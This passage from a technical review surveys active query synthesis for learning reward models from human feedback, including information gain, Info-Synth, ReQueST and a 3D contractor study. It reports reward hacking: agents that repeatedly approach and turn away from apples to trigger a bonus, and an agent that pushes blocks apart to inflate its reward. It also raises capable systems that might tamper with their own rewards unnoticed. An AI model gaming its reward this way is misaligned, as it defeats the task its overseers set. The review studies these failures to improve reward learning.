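2. For a candidate pair of trajectories, use the Bradley–Terry formula to compute the probability of each answer under each weight vector, and average over the vectors.
3. Score the pair by the volume that the less helpful answer would remove:

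$$\min\big\{1-\mathbb{E}_w[P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2\mid w)],\;1-\mathbb{E}_w[P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1\mid w)]\big\}.$$

4. Adjust the starting state and the actions to raise this score, using a gradient-based optimiser.
5. Ask the person, then multiply the belief in each weight vector by the probability it gave to the answer.

"Volume" here means the total belief before it is rescaled to sum to 1. The less likely the answer was under a weight vector, the more the belief in that vector shrinks.

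This example uses the earlier driving reward, with the progress weight known to be 1 and the off-road weight equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. The true off-road weight is −4, and we assume at first that the judge makes no mistakes, so each answer rules out part of the range entirely. The best opening query compares two segments with equal progress, one of which spends one unit of time off the road, because either answer rules out half the range. The judge picks the on-road segment, so the weight must be negative. The next query gives the off-road segment five extra units of progress. The judge now picks it, since 5 − 4 is positive, so the weight must be above −5. After five answers that each halve the range, the weight must be between −4.375 and −3.75.

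A less balanced first query would be riskier. If the off-road segment had nine extra units of progress, one answer would rule out 95% of the range but the other only 5%, so the query's score would be 5%. No query drawn from a pool of on-road footage would narrow the range.

Choosing one query at a time can be less efficient than planning a whole sequence, but the loss is limited. Under idealised assumptions, choosing one at a time removes at least $1-\varepsilon$ times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it uses $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many queries. For example, about three times as many queries are enough to remove at least 95% of the volume that the best strategy removes.

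### Why identical trajectories get a perfect score

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for judges' mistakes by giving both answers some probability. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues pointed out in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that, as a result, volume removal can give its best possible score to a query that teaches the learner nothing. For any pair, the volumes that the two answers would remove sum to 1, so the smaller one, which is the query's score, cannot exceed one half. Two identical trajectories reach this maximum, because each answer has a probability of one half whatever the weights are. Either answer halves the belief in every weight vector, and rescaling then restores the original belief.

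The objective often works in practice because the optimiser usually stops at a local optimum instead of finding the best solution. The two trajectories differ there, so the answer is more useful, but they may still be too alike for a person to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal would generate a choice between 4.9 and 5.1.

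Their alternative is to maximise information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. It can be written as

$$I=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. When one of two answers has probability $p$, the entropy is $-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit when $p$ is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's weights, which comes from the person's difficulty in choosing. A good query therefore has an answer that the learner cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

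The following table gives scores for four queries in the driving example, assuming the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The off-road weight is again equally likely to be any value from −10 to 10.

| Difference between the two segments | Volume removed in the worse case | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 |
| One unit of progress | 0.27 | 0 |
| One unit of off-road time | 0.50 | 0.76 |
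| One unit of off-road time, with five extra units of progress | 0.25 | 0.58 |

Volume removal gives the first and third queries the same score, and it ranks the second above the fourth. The second query compares two on-road segments, and its answer is uncertain only because the judge sometimes errs. Information gain is zero for both queries whose answers do not depend on the off-road weight.

*Asking Easy Questions* also claims a guarantee for choosing information-gain queries one at a time. The later journal article, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), states that information gain has no such guarantee. It adds that the guarantee for volume removal has little bearing on learning, because the volume is measured before rescaling.

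### What people made of the questions

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues compared the two objectives in user studies. Fifteen participants judged simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and twelve judged a physical robot arm reaching for a target. In each task, participants answered 15 queries from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them.

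Participants rated the information-gain queries easier to answer in all three tasks. They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, though this difference was significant only in driving and tossing, not with the physical arm. At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one based on information gain.

Depending on the task, simulated judges gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers per run with information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. Information gain also learned the weights from fewer queries. Letting judges answer "about equal" improved volume removal, partly because identical trajectories then no longer had the best score, but information gain still performed better.

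This is good evidence about which objective to use, but not about whether to search a continuous space, because Bıyık and colleagues saved time by choosing from 500,000 pairs generated from random actions. They repeated the simulations with continuous optimisation on three tasks, and information gain again did better than volume removal. They left out the robot arm because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

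Choosing queries from a large generated pool can work better than continuous search. Bıyık and Sadigh compared continuous volume removal with methods that choose ten queries at a time from 500,000 random pairs. Continuous search learned fastest on a simple linear system but did poorly on lunar-landing and tossing tasks. They suggest the optimiser got stuck in poor local optima. It was also slow, taking 79 to 189 seconds per query on the five tasks they timed, compared with about 4 to 6 seconds for the batch methods. Part of this difference is because the pool was generated in advance.

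### Info-Synth and unreliable answers

Information gain leads to easy questions only if the learner has a realistic model of which questions people find easy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a larger difference in reward always makes the answer more certain. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle to compare two options that have little in common.

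Their model treats each option as a point in a space and each person as an ideal point $w$ in the same space. The person tends to prefer the option closer to $w$. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the squared distances from $w$ to the two options, the probability of choosing the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{D_2-D_1}{c\sqrt{D_1^2+D_2^2}},$$

where $c$ sets the amount of noise. The denominator makes judgements less reliable when the options are far from the ideal point.

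For example, suppose two options lie on a line at equal distances either side of a midpoint, the person's ideal point is one unit from that midpoint, and $c=0.25$. The person chooses the option closer to the ideal point 75% of the time when the options are 0.1 from the midpoint, 98% of the time when they are 1 away, and 75% again when they are 10 away. The idea is plausible, but Nadagouda and colleagues did not measure whether people become less reliable when the options are very close together or very far apart.

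Their method, Info-Synth, builds a query from this model without scoring a list of candidates. It centres the pair on the learner's best estimate of the ideal point, which makes the two answers equally likely. It places the options on opposite sides of that estimate, along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain, and sets the distance between them with a one-dimensional search. Each option's distance from the centre is roughly the square root of the belief's total variance. For example, if the standard deviations are 4 in one direction and 3 in the other, each option lies about 5 from the centre along the first direction. The options move closer together as the learner becomes more certain.

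Nadagouda and colleagues tested Info-Synth in three settings. On artificial four-dimensional data, it estimated the ideal point more accurately than random queries or the best queries from a pool built from 500 points. It also beat an earlier synthesis method when answers were noisy, but the two performed similarly when there was almost no noise. This comparison favours Info-Synth because the earlier method was designed for a different response model.

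The second setting used people's preferences between summaries of online posts. The learner could not show an arbitrary point in the space as a summary, so it looked for existing pairs close to the ideal query. This gave accuracy comparable to searching the whole pool for the most informative pair, with about the same number of judgements but much less computing time.

In the third setting, the learner tuned three numbers that control how strongly a simulated wheeled robot corrects its errors when following a path. Each query compared the motions produced by two choices of these numbers. A program picked the motion that stayed closer to the path, but made some random mistakes. Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in every experiment, although choosing queries from a pool did about as well in some of them.

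### Learning a predictive controller's objective

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) compares pool-based and synthesised queries for a predictive controller. Such a controller predicts the results of different action sequences, finds the one that minimises an objective, carries out its first action and then plans again. The objective plays the role of a reward model, except that lower scores are better. The task was to bring three masses connected by springs to rest. A program judged pairs of trajectories and chose the one that settled sooner, or the one with the smaller peak force if both took equally long.

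Both methods began with 20 judged pairs and added 20 more. To choose from 280 pairs, the pool-based method multiplied the learner's uncertainty about the answer by the sum of two distances, the first between the pair and those already judged and the second between the pair's own two trajectories. Without the second distance, the method would tend to pick pairs of nearly identical trajectories, for much the same reason as volume removal does.

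The synthesis method picks a starting state far from those already used. From that state, it runs the current learned controller and another chosen at random from the initial controllers and those learned in earlier rounds. The judge compares the two results. This method is simpler than volume removal because it doesn't use an optimiser to find the most informative pair.

El Hasnaouy and colleagues tested the controllers from 200 starting states and compared them with one trained on all 300 available pairs.

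| Training data | Judged pairs | Average settling time (steps) | Longest settling time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pairs and full pool | 300 | 8.86 | 17 |
| Initial pairs and selected pairs | 40 | 8.48 | 13 |
| Initial pairs and synthesised pairs | 40 | 9.55 | 19 |

Both methods outperformed random selection from the pool, so choosing queries carefully saved many judgements. But synthesis had no clear advantage over pool-based selection. The judge preferred the pool-based controller to the controller trained on 300 pairs in tests from 101 starting states, and preferred the synthesis-based controller to it in tests from 98. In 61 of those 98 wins, the two controllers tied on settling time and the synthesis-based one won because its peak force was smaller. The pool-based controller won 35 of its 101 this way.

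El Hasnaouy and colleagues acknowledge that their synthesis method has no term that encourages exploration and can get stuck. The count of 40 judgements is also slightly too low, because in each round they trained two versions of the objective and kept the one that performed better on ten test runs, which in practice would require an extra human judgement.

### Fewer judgements or better performance under shift

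These studies mostly support the claim that synthesised queries reduce the number of judgements needed, but the evidence is mixed. Sadigh and colleagues report faster convergence with synthesised queries than with queries that were not synthesised or not actively chosen. Nadagouda and colleagues found gains over selecting queries from a pool in some settings, but the predictive-controller study found none.

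None of these studies compares synthesised queries with pool-based ones to test whether synthesis also makes the learned reward work better under shift, for example in new starting states. The predictive controllers were tested from new starting states, but these came from the same range as in training. Nadagouda and colleagues report no tests on paths or starting states withheld from the queries. Most of the other experiments measure alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors.

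High alignment does not guarantee good performance after a shift. Suppose the true weights are (4, 1) and the learned weights are (4, 0), which gives an alignment of 0.97. If the second feature barely varies in training, the error seldom matters. In a new environment, option A may have one more unit of the first feature than option B but five fewer of the second. A's true reward is then 1 lower than B's, but its learned reward is 4 higher.

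A user study in the journal article by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues comes closest to a test under distribution shift. Fifteen people trained a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 volume-removal queries. The researchers then trained policies on the learned rewards and ran them in altered versions of the task.

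Participants significantly preferred the robot trained with queries. The demonstration-based reward often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, and some robots using it did not reach for the goal when the obstacle was closer than in training. The comparison is encouraging for preference queries, but it does not show that synthesising them helped, because no group answered queries from a pool. The demonstrations were also poor because the arm was difficult to control by keyboard. Participants did not find the query-based system easier overall, and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each new query.

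### What linear features and known dynamics provide

With a linear reward, an answer about one segment is evidence about every other segment with the same features. If the features are complete and the learned weights are accurate, the reward is also accurate in new environments, including those with different dynamics. Reducing the number of human judgements needed and improving transfer are then nearly the same problem, because both depend on estimating a few weights.

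However, the features already encode much of what would otherwise have to be learned. In the driving simulator, one feature is the average of $e^{-30d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest lane centre. A person wrote the peak at the lane centre into this formula, so the queries only had to determine the feature's weight. A neural network would also have to learn from comparisons that the peak is at the centre.

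A missing feature is more serious than a badly estimated weight. If the learner's features do not include off-road time, two segments that differ only in off-road time are identical to it. Comparing them has zero information gain, so the optimiser will not favour that query. Informative queries reduce uncertainty only among rewards to which the learner already assigns some probability.

More flexible rewards avoid some of this dependence on hand-written features but make queries harder to choose. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replace the linear reward with a Gaussian process in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can represent curved functions and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. They avoid neural networks because networks need more data, which can cancel out the data saved by active queries.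 A network also has far too many weights to track a belief over them as volume removal does, so neural rewards need other acquisition functions, such as disagreement within an ensemble.

Known dynamics ensure that a synthesised trajectory is physically possible. Without them, an optimiser that changed states freely could make a car jump sideways through a wall, and the person would be judging something that can never happen. A learned dynamics model only partly solves this problem, because the search may exploit the model's errors just as a policy exploits a reward model's. Reddy and colleagues use a learned generative model, control how realistic the trajectories must be, and explicitly aim to learn a reward that transfers to new environments.

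## Do queries about imagined behaviour make reward models transfer?

ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) shows people imagined behaviour so that a neural reward model can learn about situations the agent has not yet encountered. Reddy and colleagues designed it for tasks where the dynamics, the reward and the unsafe states are initially unknown. In tests with simulated users, its reward models generalised to new starting states far better than models trained on real behaviour. Much of this advantage probably came from the range of situations its generator could already depict, and it is unclear how much the optimisation added.

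In ReQueST, the user watches one imagined trajectory and labels each transition as good, unsafe or neutral, rather than comparing trajectories. Reddy and colleagues mention that comparisons could replace these labels, but only later studies tested comparisons.

### How ReQueST builds a query

The method first learns two models, one that generates initial states and one that predicts what follows from each action. Both learn from transitions collected using another policy. Leike and Reddy (2019) say in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* that these could be random trajectories or safe demonstrations by an expert. In tasks with images, another network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, so the optimiser does not have to search over thousands of pixels.

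Together the two models give a probability to any imagined trajectory $\tau$:

$$p(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

This formula has no term for how likely the actions are, so it does not penalise steering a car off the road as long as the resulting states are plausible under the dynamics model. A query can therefore include behaviour that the recorded policy never produced.

The reward model is an ensemble of classifiers. Each network predicts the probabilities of the three labels, and a fixed value for each label turns these into an expected reward. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented the method for a racing game, using four networks and setting good to 10, neutral to 0 and unsafe to −1. With these values, a step with a 10% chance of being good and a 90% chance of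 being unsafe has an expected reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is higher than the 0 for a step that is certainly neutral. The agent can therefore have an incentive to take risks even when the reward model predicts the danger accurately.

ReQueST searches for trajectories with four acquisition functions:

1. **Uncertainty** is high where the networks disagree. The score is the average KL divergence between each network's prediction and the ensemble's average prediction.
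2. **High predicted reward** brings up behaviour that the reward model may be overrating.
3. **Low predicted reward** brings up behaviour that the model considers bad, which often includes unsafe states.
4. **Novelty** is high for trajectories unlike those the user has already labelled.

The first score separates disagreement between the networks from uncertainty they share. Suppose two networks give a state a 90% chance of being unsafe and the other two give it 10%. The average is 50%, and the disagreement is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If all four networks give 50%, the disagreement is zero. This measure of disagreement is the same quantity as information gain, with the ensemble representing the learner's belief.

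Disagreement between the networks cannot reveal an error they all share. If every network in the earlier driving example overrated the short cut by the same amount, uncertainty queries would not single it out. A high-reward query would show it, because the short cut scores best, and the user would label the steps on the grass unsafe. In effect, the method shows what a policy optimiser would do with the current reward model before any agent does it. Low-reward queries can correct the opposite mistake, underrating good behaviour, which an ordinary online system seldom has the chance to fix.

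An optimiser that cared only about these scores could produce nonsense, so the method searches for the trajectory that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\ln p(\tau),$$

where $J$ is one of the four acquisition functions and $\lambda$ sets the weight on realism. The following invented numbers show how the choice of query depends on $\lambda$.

| Candidate query | Acquisition score | Log probability | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 |
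|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.05 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.05 | **−0.95** |
| Drifting onto the verge | 0.30 | −3 | 0.30 | 0.27 | **0.00** | −2.70 |
| Crossing a field | 0.50 | −6 | 0.50 | **0.44** | −0.10 | −5.50 |
| A smear of colours | 0.65 | −40 | **0.65** | 0.25 | −3.35 | −39.35 |

The method would show the user a meaningless blur if it gave no weight to realism, but too much weight would make it show ordinary driving, which the reward model has mostly learned about already.

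The full procedure alternates between building queries and fitting the reward model.

1. For each acquisition function in turn, find a trajectory that maximises the score above, using gradient-based optimisation.
2. Ask the user to label every transition in it.
3. Add the labels to the dataset and retrain the ensemble.
4. Repeat until the user is satisfied with the reward model.
5. Deploy an agent that plans with the learned dynamics and rewards, carries out the first part of its plan and then plans again.

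Nobody runs an agent in the real environment until the last step.

### Three tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues simulated the user with a program in all three of their experiments, and ran each experiment with only three random seeds. Their two baselines used queries about real behaviour in the training environment. One showed trajectories from a random policy, and the other showed trajectories from an agent maximising the current reward model, much as in the standard training loop.

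The first task was to classify images of handwritten digits, which involves no sequence of decisions. The training environment contained the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment 0 to 4. The baselines could only use queries about digits from the training environment. ReQueST could also generate images of the digits 0 to 4 for the user to label, and it performed much better in the test environment.

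In the second task, an agent moved around a square with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite corner. It started beside the goal, at (0, 0), in training and near the trap, at (1, 1), in the test. An agent that starts beside the goal finds it at once and has no reason to explore further, so the baselines never learned about the trap. Their agents failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST generated states in and around the trap, and the user labelled them. The finished reward model detected every unsafe state, and the deployed agent never entered one. In Leike and Reddy's plots, its success rate fluctuated between about 0.6 and 0.8, so some runs avoided the trap without reaching the goal.

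The third task was Car Racing, a top-down video game in which the agent earns reward by driving onto new patches of road and should avoid the grass. ReQueST's return peaked at around 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. Runs started in the same way in training and in the test, so the experiment tested generalisation from the behaviour the user labelled to the behaviour of the deployed agent, but not to new starting states.

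The clips that the method built for Car Racing with a fully trained reward model show roughly what each acquisition function contributes. In the uncertainty query, the car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down. In the high-reward query it followed the road round a bend, and in the low-reward query it drove onto the grass as fast as possible. In the novelty query it stood still, which is unusual behaviour but not very interesting to ask about.

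Reddy and colleagues also removed acquisition functions to see which ones mattered, and found that this depended on the task and on how many labels the system had already collected. The best value of $\lambda$ also varied between tasks. Someone applying the method to a new problem would therefore have to choose both the acquisition functions and $\lambda$, and would need some way to measure success while doing so.

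### How much the generator already covered

The digit generator was trained on images of all ten digits, including the digits 0 to 4 that made up the shift, whereas the baselines' queries were limited to 5 to 9. A fairer baseline would have had the user label real images of 0 to 4 from the generator's training data. If it had done as well, the gain would have come from access to those images rather than from synthesis.

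Navigation has a similar problem. The method could place a query anywhere in the square, so it easily reached the trap. In a realistic task, the generator would first have to learn what the region near the trap looks like, from data that may not include it. Reddy and colleagues themselves call the comparison of realism weights in the navigation task a sanity check.

They also tested random samples from the generator, which use no acquisition function, and in two of the three domains these accounted for much of the improvement. This makes sense if the main obstacle is coverage. If the trap filled 5% of the square, a hundred random points would include at least one in the trap with probability $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. If it filled only 0.05%, that probability would fall to about 5%, and optimisation would matter more. These percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that optimised queries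 have the greatest advantage when the dangerous region is tiny, and the published tasks are easier than that.

When there was no shift between training and test, ReQueST matched or did worse than the baselines that used real behaviour in every environment except Car Racing. This fits the coverage explanation, since real trajectories already show the training environment without a generator's errors, and imagined ones may add little. In Car Racing, ReQueST did much better even though training and test runs started in the same way, perhaps because the baselines' clips showed too little of the driving that the deployed agent had to do.

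The improvement under shift is still real, and turning unlabelled recordings into useful queries has practical value because such recordings are often plentiful. But selecting real clips from the same recordings would often work just as well. Synthesis is necessary only when the recordings lack the behaviour itself and the generator can still depict it correctly, for instance because it was trained on footage of the car, the road and the grass, but never of the car crossing the grass at speed.

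ReQueST's claim to learn about unsafe states without visiting them is true of the reward-learning phase, but not necessarily of the earlier phase that collects data to train the generator. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* that the original dynamics models learned from random exploration, which could itself be unsafe. If a random policy drove onto the grass a thousand times while collecting that data, the system has avoided only later visits.

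### Human contractors in a 3D environment

Rahtz and colleagues tested whether ReQueST would work with people supplying all the data, in a world more complicated than a square or a flat racetrack. Their agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view, and its task was to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two apples lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button.

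The arena had two versions, each with a different danger. One had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the reward depended on the distance between two movable blocks, so the agent could raise its own reward by pushing them apart. Touching a block counted as unsafe. Each version came in three sizes, with more room for error in the larger arenas.

Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arenas while trying to stay safe. Their 15,000 trajectories, about ten million frames, were used to train the dynamics models. The reward data took only 10 person-hours. A contractor watched a clip of up to 50 frames and drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment, instead of choosing one of three labels. Such a curve, known as a reward sketch, contains far more information than one comparison, and the sketches supplied about 25,000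 reward values in total.

The contractors sketched in two rounds. The first used 500 clips that the dynamics model generated from random actions. The researchers trained a reward model on these sketches, then used gradient descent to generate 200 more clips for the second round, half with the highest predicted reward they could find and half with the lowest. They did not use the uncertainty or novelty scores.

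In the arena with a cliff edge, ReQueST's whole process led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning. All of ReQueST's falls were mistakes by contractors as they explored. The standard agent, which learned from the true reward, ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stop falling. ReQueST's agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its test episodes.

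The contrast was starker in the arena with blocks. The standard agent moved the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high until the episode ended, and it barely performed the task. Only ReQueST trained a capable agent there, because its reward came from people's judgements of the clips and not from the blocks.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, trained new dynamics models on the rest, and collected new sketches. The resulting agents were about as safe as before. This is the best evidence that a system can learn to avoid unsafe states that appear nowhere in its training data. It worked because agents in these arenas visibly approach a danger before they reach it. Contractors were told to give the lowest possible value as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, so the reward model could learn to assign low reward there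 without an example of a fall.

Some dangers come with no such warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where one small movement of the gripper would drop it. They suggest practising with plastic cups, in the hope that the dynamics model will generalise. Staying close to behaviour that people have approved might also be enough in some tasks, but it would not have been in the arena with blocks, because the blocks lay on the way to the apples.

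### What the 3D study leaves open about optimised queries

No comparison in the study isolates the effect of the 200 optimised clips. That would have required training another reward model on 700 sketches of random clips and deploying it in the same way. The researchers did vary the number of sketches, and performance levelled off after roughly 250, but those subsets mixed random and optimised clips. The agent therefore gained little from more sketches of this mixture, but the result does not show whether random clips alone would have sufficed.

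The failure of simpler labels suggests that optimised queries may work least well when examples of success are rarest, which is when they would be most useful. When contractors could label moments only as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the first reward model had few examples from which to learn what "good" meant. The second round was supposed to find more informative clips, but it depended on that model. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the optimiser also struggled because sparse rewards give it no gradient to follow. Most small changes to the actions leave the predicted reward the same, whereas a sketch that rises as the agent approaches an apple provides a gradient from the start.

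The reward in the successful runs was partly programmed. A contractor's sketch rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to zero once the apple vanished, so the best behaviour under the sketches alone would be to stand next to an apple and never eat it. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward went above 0.7 and then fell below 0.1 within 15 steps, as happens when the agent eats an apple. Some agents triggered the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, then looking back and doing it again. This reward hacking occurred despite two rounds of queries, though the flaw was in the bonus rather than the sketches.

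The agent's planner was also deliberately weak. At each step it chose the best of 128 random action sequences. A reward model can have many errors that 128 random tries will rarely find but that a policy trained for millions of steps would discover, so the results give little evidence of how well the reward model would work under stronger optimisation. The study also tests safe exploration more than transfer, because the agents worked in the same kinds of arena that the contractors had explored and were not tested from a new distribution of starting states.

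### Informative queries that people cannot judge

People had trouble answering optimised queries long before anyone used them to learn rewards. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a 1992 attempt by Lang and Baum to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by letting an algorithm construct its own queries. The algorithm typically showed people images such as a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and their answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

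The algorithm's choice was reasonable for learning the boundary between categories, because cases near the boundary are the most informative. But people also label those cases least consistently. Angluin and colleagues concluded that a learner should accept "I don't know" as an answer. They argued that when a person cannot tell whether a blurry image is a 5 or a 7, it does not matter how the trained classifier labels it.

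That argument is less reassuring when the categories are safe and unsafe. A clip may be hard to judge because the behaviour is borderline, in which case either answer might do, or because the generator has rendered a dangerous scene badly. In the second case, the corresponding real scene would be clear, and the reward model would need to judge it correctly.

The realism weight $\lambda$ addresses this problem only indirectly. It favours trajectories that are probable given the generator's data, and a clear picture of a rare event can be less probable than a slightly smeared picture of a common one. Raising $\lambda$ enough to remove the smears may also remove the rare events, which are the main reason to synthesise queries. ReQueST has no model of whether a person can judge a trajectory, which is a different property from how likely the trajectory is under the generator.

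Simulated users hide how hard some queries would be for people to label, because a program can label any query. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that the simulated user in Car Racing was a reward model trained on a large number of expert and random trajectories. It would give a confident label to an image that meant nothing to a human viewer, with no guarantee that the label was right. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some Car Racing queries could be incomprehensible.

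The human contractors in Rahtz and colleagues' study had to judge clips in which apples shimmered in and out of view and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Their instructions were to sketch a value of zero when they could not tell what was happening. Zero was also the value for a view with no apples, and it was much higher than the value for danger. If the generator tended to fail near the edge of the arena, this rule would have taught the reward model that the edge was harmless. Letting contractors skip such frames would have avoided the problem.

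Better video models will remove some of these failures. Rahtz and colleagues thought they were limited mainly by the design of their dynamics model, because adding data beyond about 100,000 trajectories promised little improvement. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) has since described Dreamer 4, an agent that improves its policy entirely on imagined trajectories scored by a learned reward. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), the agent plays Minecraft and learned largely from recorded video and actions. Its imagined trajectories are synthetic experience that no person judges, but they suggest that a generator can now depict far more complicated worlds than an arena with three apples.

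According to the same survey, fidelity remains a problem because errors build up along an imagined trajectory, and because a simulator that stays fixed while the policy changes fails most often on the states that the changed policy visits. One recent robotics system therefore adds the updated policy's trajectories to the simulator's training data. An optimiser that searches for uncertain or unfamiliar behaviour causes the same problem for a generator, but a safety-conscious experimenter cannot collect new recordings of unsafe behaviour to fix it.

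### Whether people recognise danger when they see it

ReQueST also assumes that a person who sees a clear clip of an unsafe state will recognise it as unsafe. Kazantzidis and colleagues provide some evidence about this from Car Racing. Two people were given the same 600 queries about pairs of imagined clips and asked whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better. Both skipped 172 queries, for reasons that included visual glitches and ambiguous scenes. Of the rest, 325 involved at least one unsafe clip and 103 involved none.

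When both people gave an answer, they disagreed on 6 of 293 queries that involved danger (about 2%) and on 22 of 97 others (about 23%). They agreed much more about danger than about driving style. But the 2% figure excludes clips that either person found too unclear to answer, and driving on grass is an easy danger to spot.

High agreement matters because errors on these queries do a lot of damage. Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted some of the answers and retrained the reward models. Their most robust method kept the car on the road when 60% of the answers about safe driving were wrong. When the errors were in queries involving danger, it showed some resistance up to an error rate of 10% but broke down beyond 15%. A generator that makes one dangerous scene in six look harmless could therefore ruin the result.

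Rahtz and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for today's practical tasks, but warn that it may fail for more capable systems, which could tamper with their own rewards in ways that people do not recognise. A clip of an agent changing a file, unlike a clip of a car on the grass, may not show everything relevant to safety. Better queries cannot solve that problem, and Rahtz and colleagues point instead to research on helping people supervise behaviour that they could not judge unaided.

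### Optimised clips against clips that a person drove

Kazantzidis and colleagues also ran the comparison that comes closest to isolating the optimiser's effect. They used one learned simulator of Car Racing to produce two sets of clips. ReQueST's optimisation generated the first set. For the second, a person played the game inside the simulator with the arrow keys for ten episodes of about 30 seconds, deliberately driving onto the grass as well as driving properly. A person then labelled the steps in both sets as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward models had the same design.

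Clips that a person drove led to a higher average return than optimised clips at every number of labels tested. For the best model from each method, the difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p=0.06$ in a one-sided test with ten runs each). There was no difference in how often the car left the road. The driven clips were also more varied, averaging 25.6 on a measure of diversity, compared with 14.4 for the optimised clips.

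The difference in time was much clearer. ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to build each 50-step clip. Its best model needed 75 clips, so the user spent about four hours waiting, on top of about 100 minutes of labelling. Playing the game to produce clips took five minutes in total, and the best model trained on those clips needed about an hour of labelling. Faster computers would shorten ReQueST's wait, but more complex tasks would lengthen it.

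This result weakens the case for optimisation but not for synthetic queries, because the generator produced the clips in both conditions. A person at the controls knows what is worth asking about, and the acquisition functions are meant to approximate that knowledge. But an optimiser can expose an error that nobody suspected, and ReQueST's clips covered a few regions of the state space that the driven clips missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these were probably rare situations that matter little, and suggest training on driven clips first and then running a few rounds of optimisation to fill any gaps.

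### Comparisons of imagined behaviour

Kazantzidis and colleagues also replaced the step-by-step labels with comparisons of 20-step imagined clips, a variant that Reddy and colleagues had left untested. A comparison took about 7 seconds and a single label about 1.7 seconds, so the two are best compared by how much of the person's time they take. After 20 minutes of either kind of feedback, comparisons led to considerably higher returns than labels. The best comparison-based models used 500 comparisons, or about an hour of work. The clips came from a person's driving and were paired at random, so this result supports comparing imagined behaviour but doesn't show that optimising that behaviour helps.

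*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) selects comparisons actively. The agent plans by imagining many action sequences, keeping those with the highest predicted reward, sampling new sequences near them, and repeating. The method stores some trajectories from every stage of this search. Early trajectories are varied and often poor, while late ones are those the reward model currently scores highly, so a pair from different stages is easier to tell apart than two from the last stage. The method then selects the pairs with the highest information gain as queries. Because planning has already produced the trajectories, this avoids ReQueST's separate, computationally demanding optimisation.

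In the experiments, a program answered the queries without errors and skipped pairs that were too close to rank. The table shows how many runs in the environment each method used, first to learn about the environment in general and then to learn the task. Both methods used the same number of comparisons in each task. The third task is scored by average true reward, and values nearer zero are better.

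| Task | Liu and colleagues: runs | Result | *PEBBLE*: runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, coordinates | 1,000 + 30 | 100% success | 150 + 200 | 100% success |
| Maze, images | 2,000 + 800 | 25% success | 5,000 + 3,300 | 0% success |
| Itch scratching | 2,500 + 8 | −26.9 | 150 + 100 | −46.1 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the second number in each pair, which is much lower for their method, but when the first number is included, their method used more runs than *PEBBLE* in two of the three tasks. They argue that one dynamics model can serve many users with different preferences, so a new one need not be trained for each user. This is an advantage if the environment stays the same. The experiments do not show that imagined comparisons produce a better reward model than real ones, because the two methods also differ in how the agent chooses its actions, and none of the tests involves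 a distribution shift.

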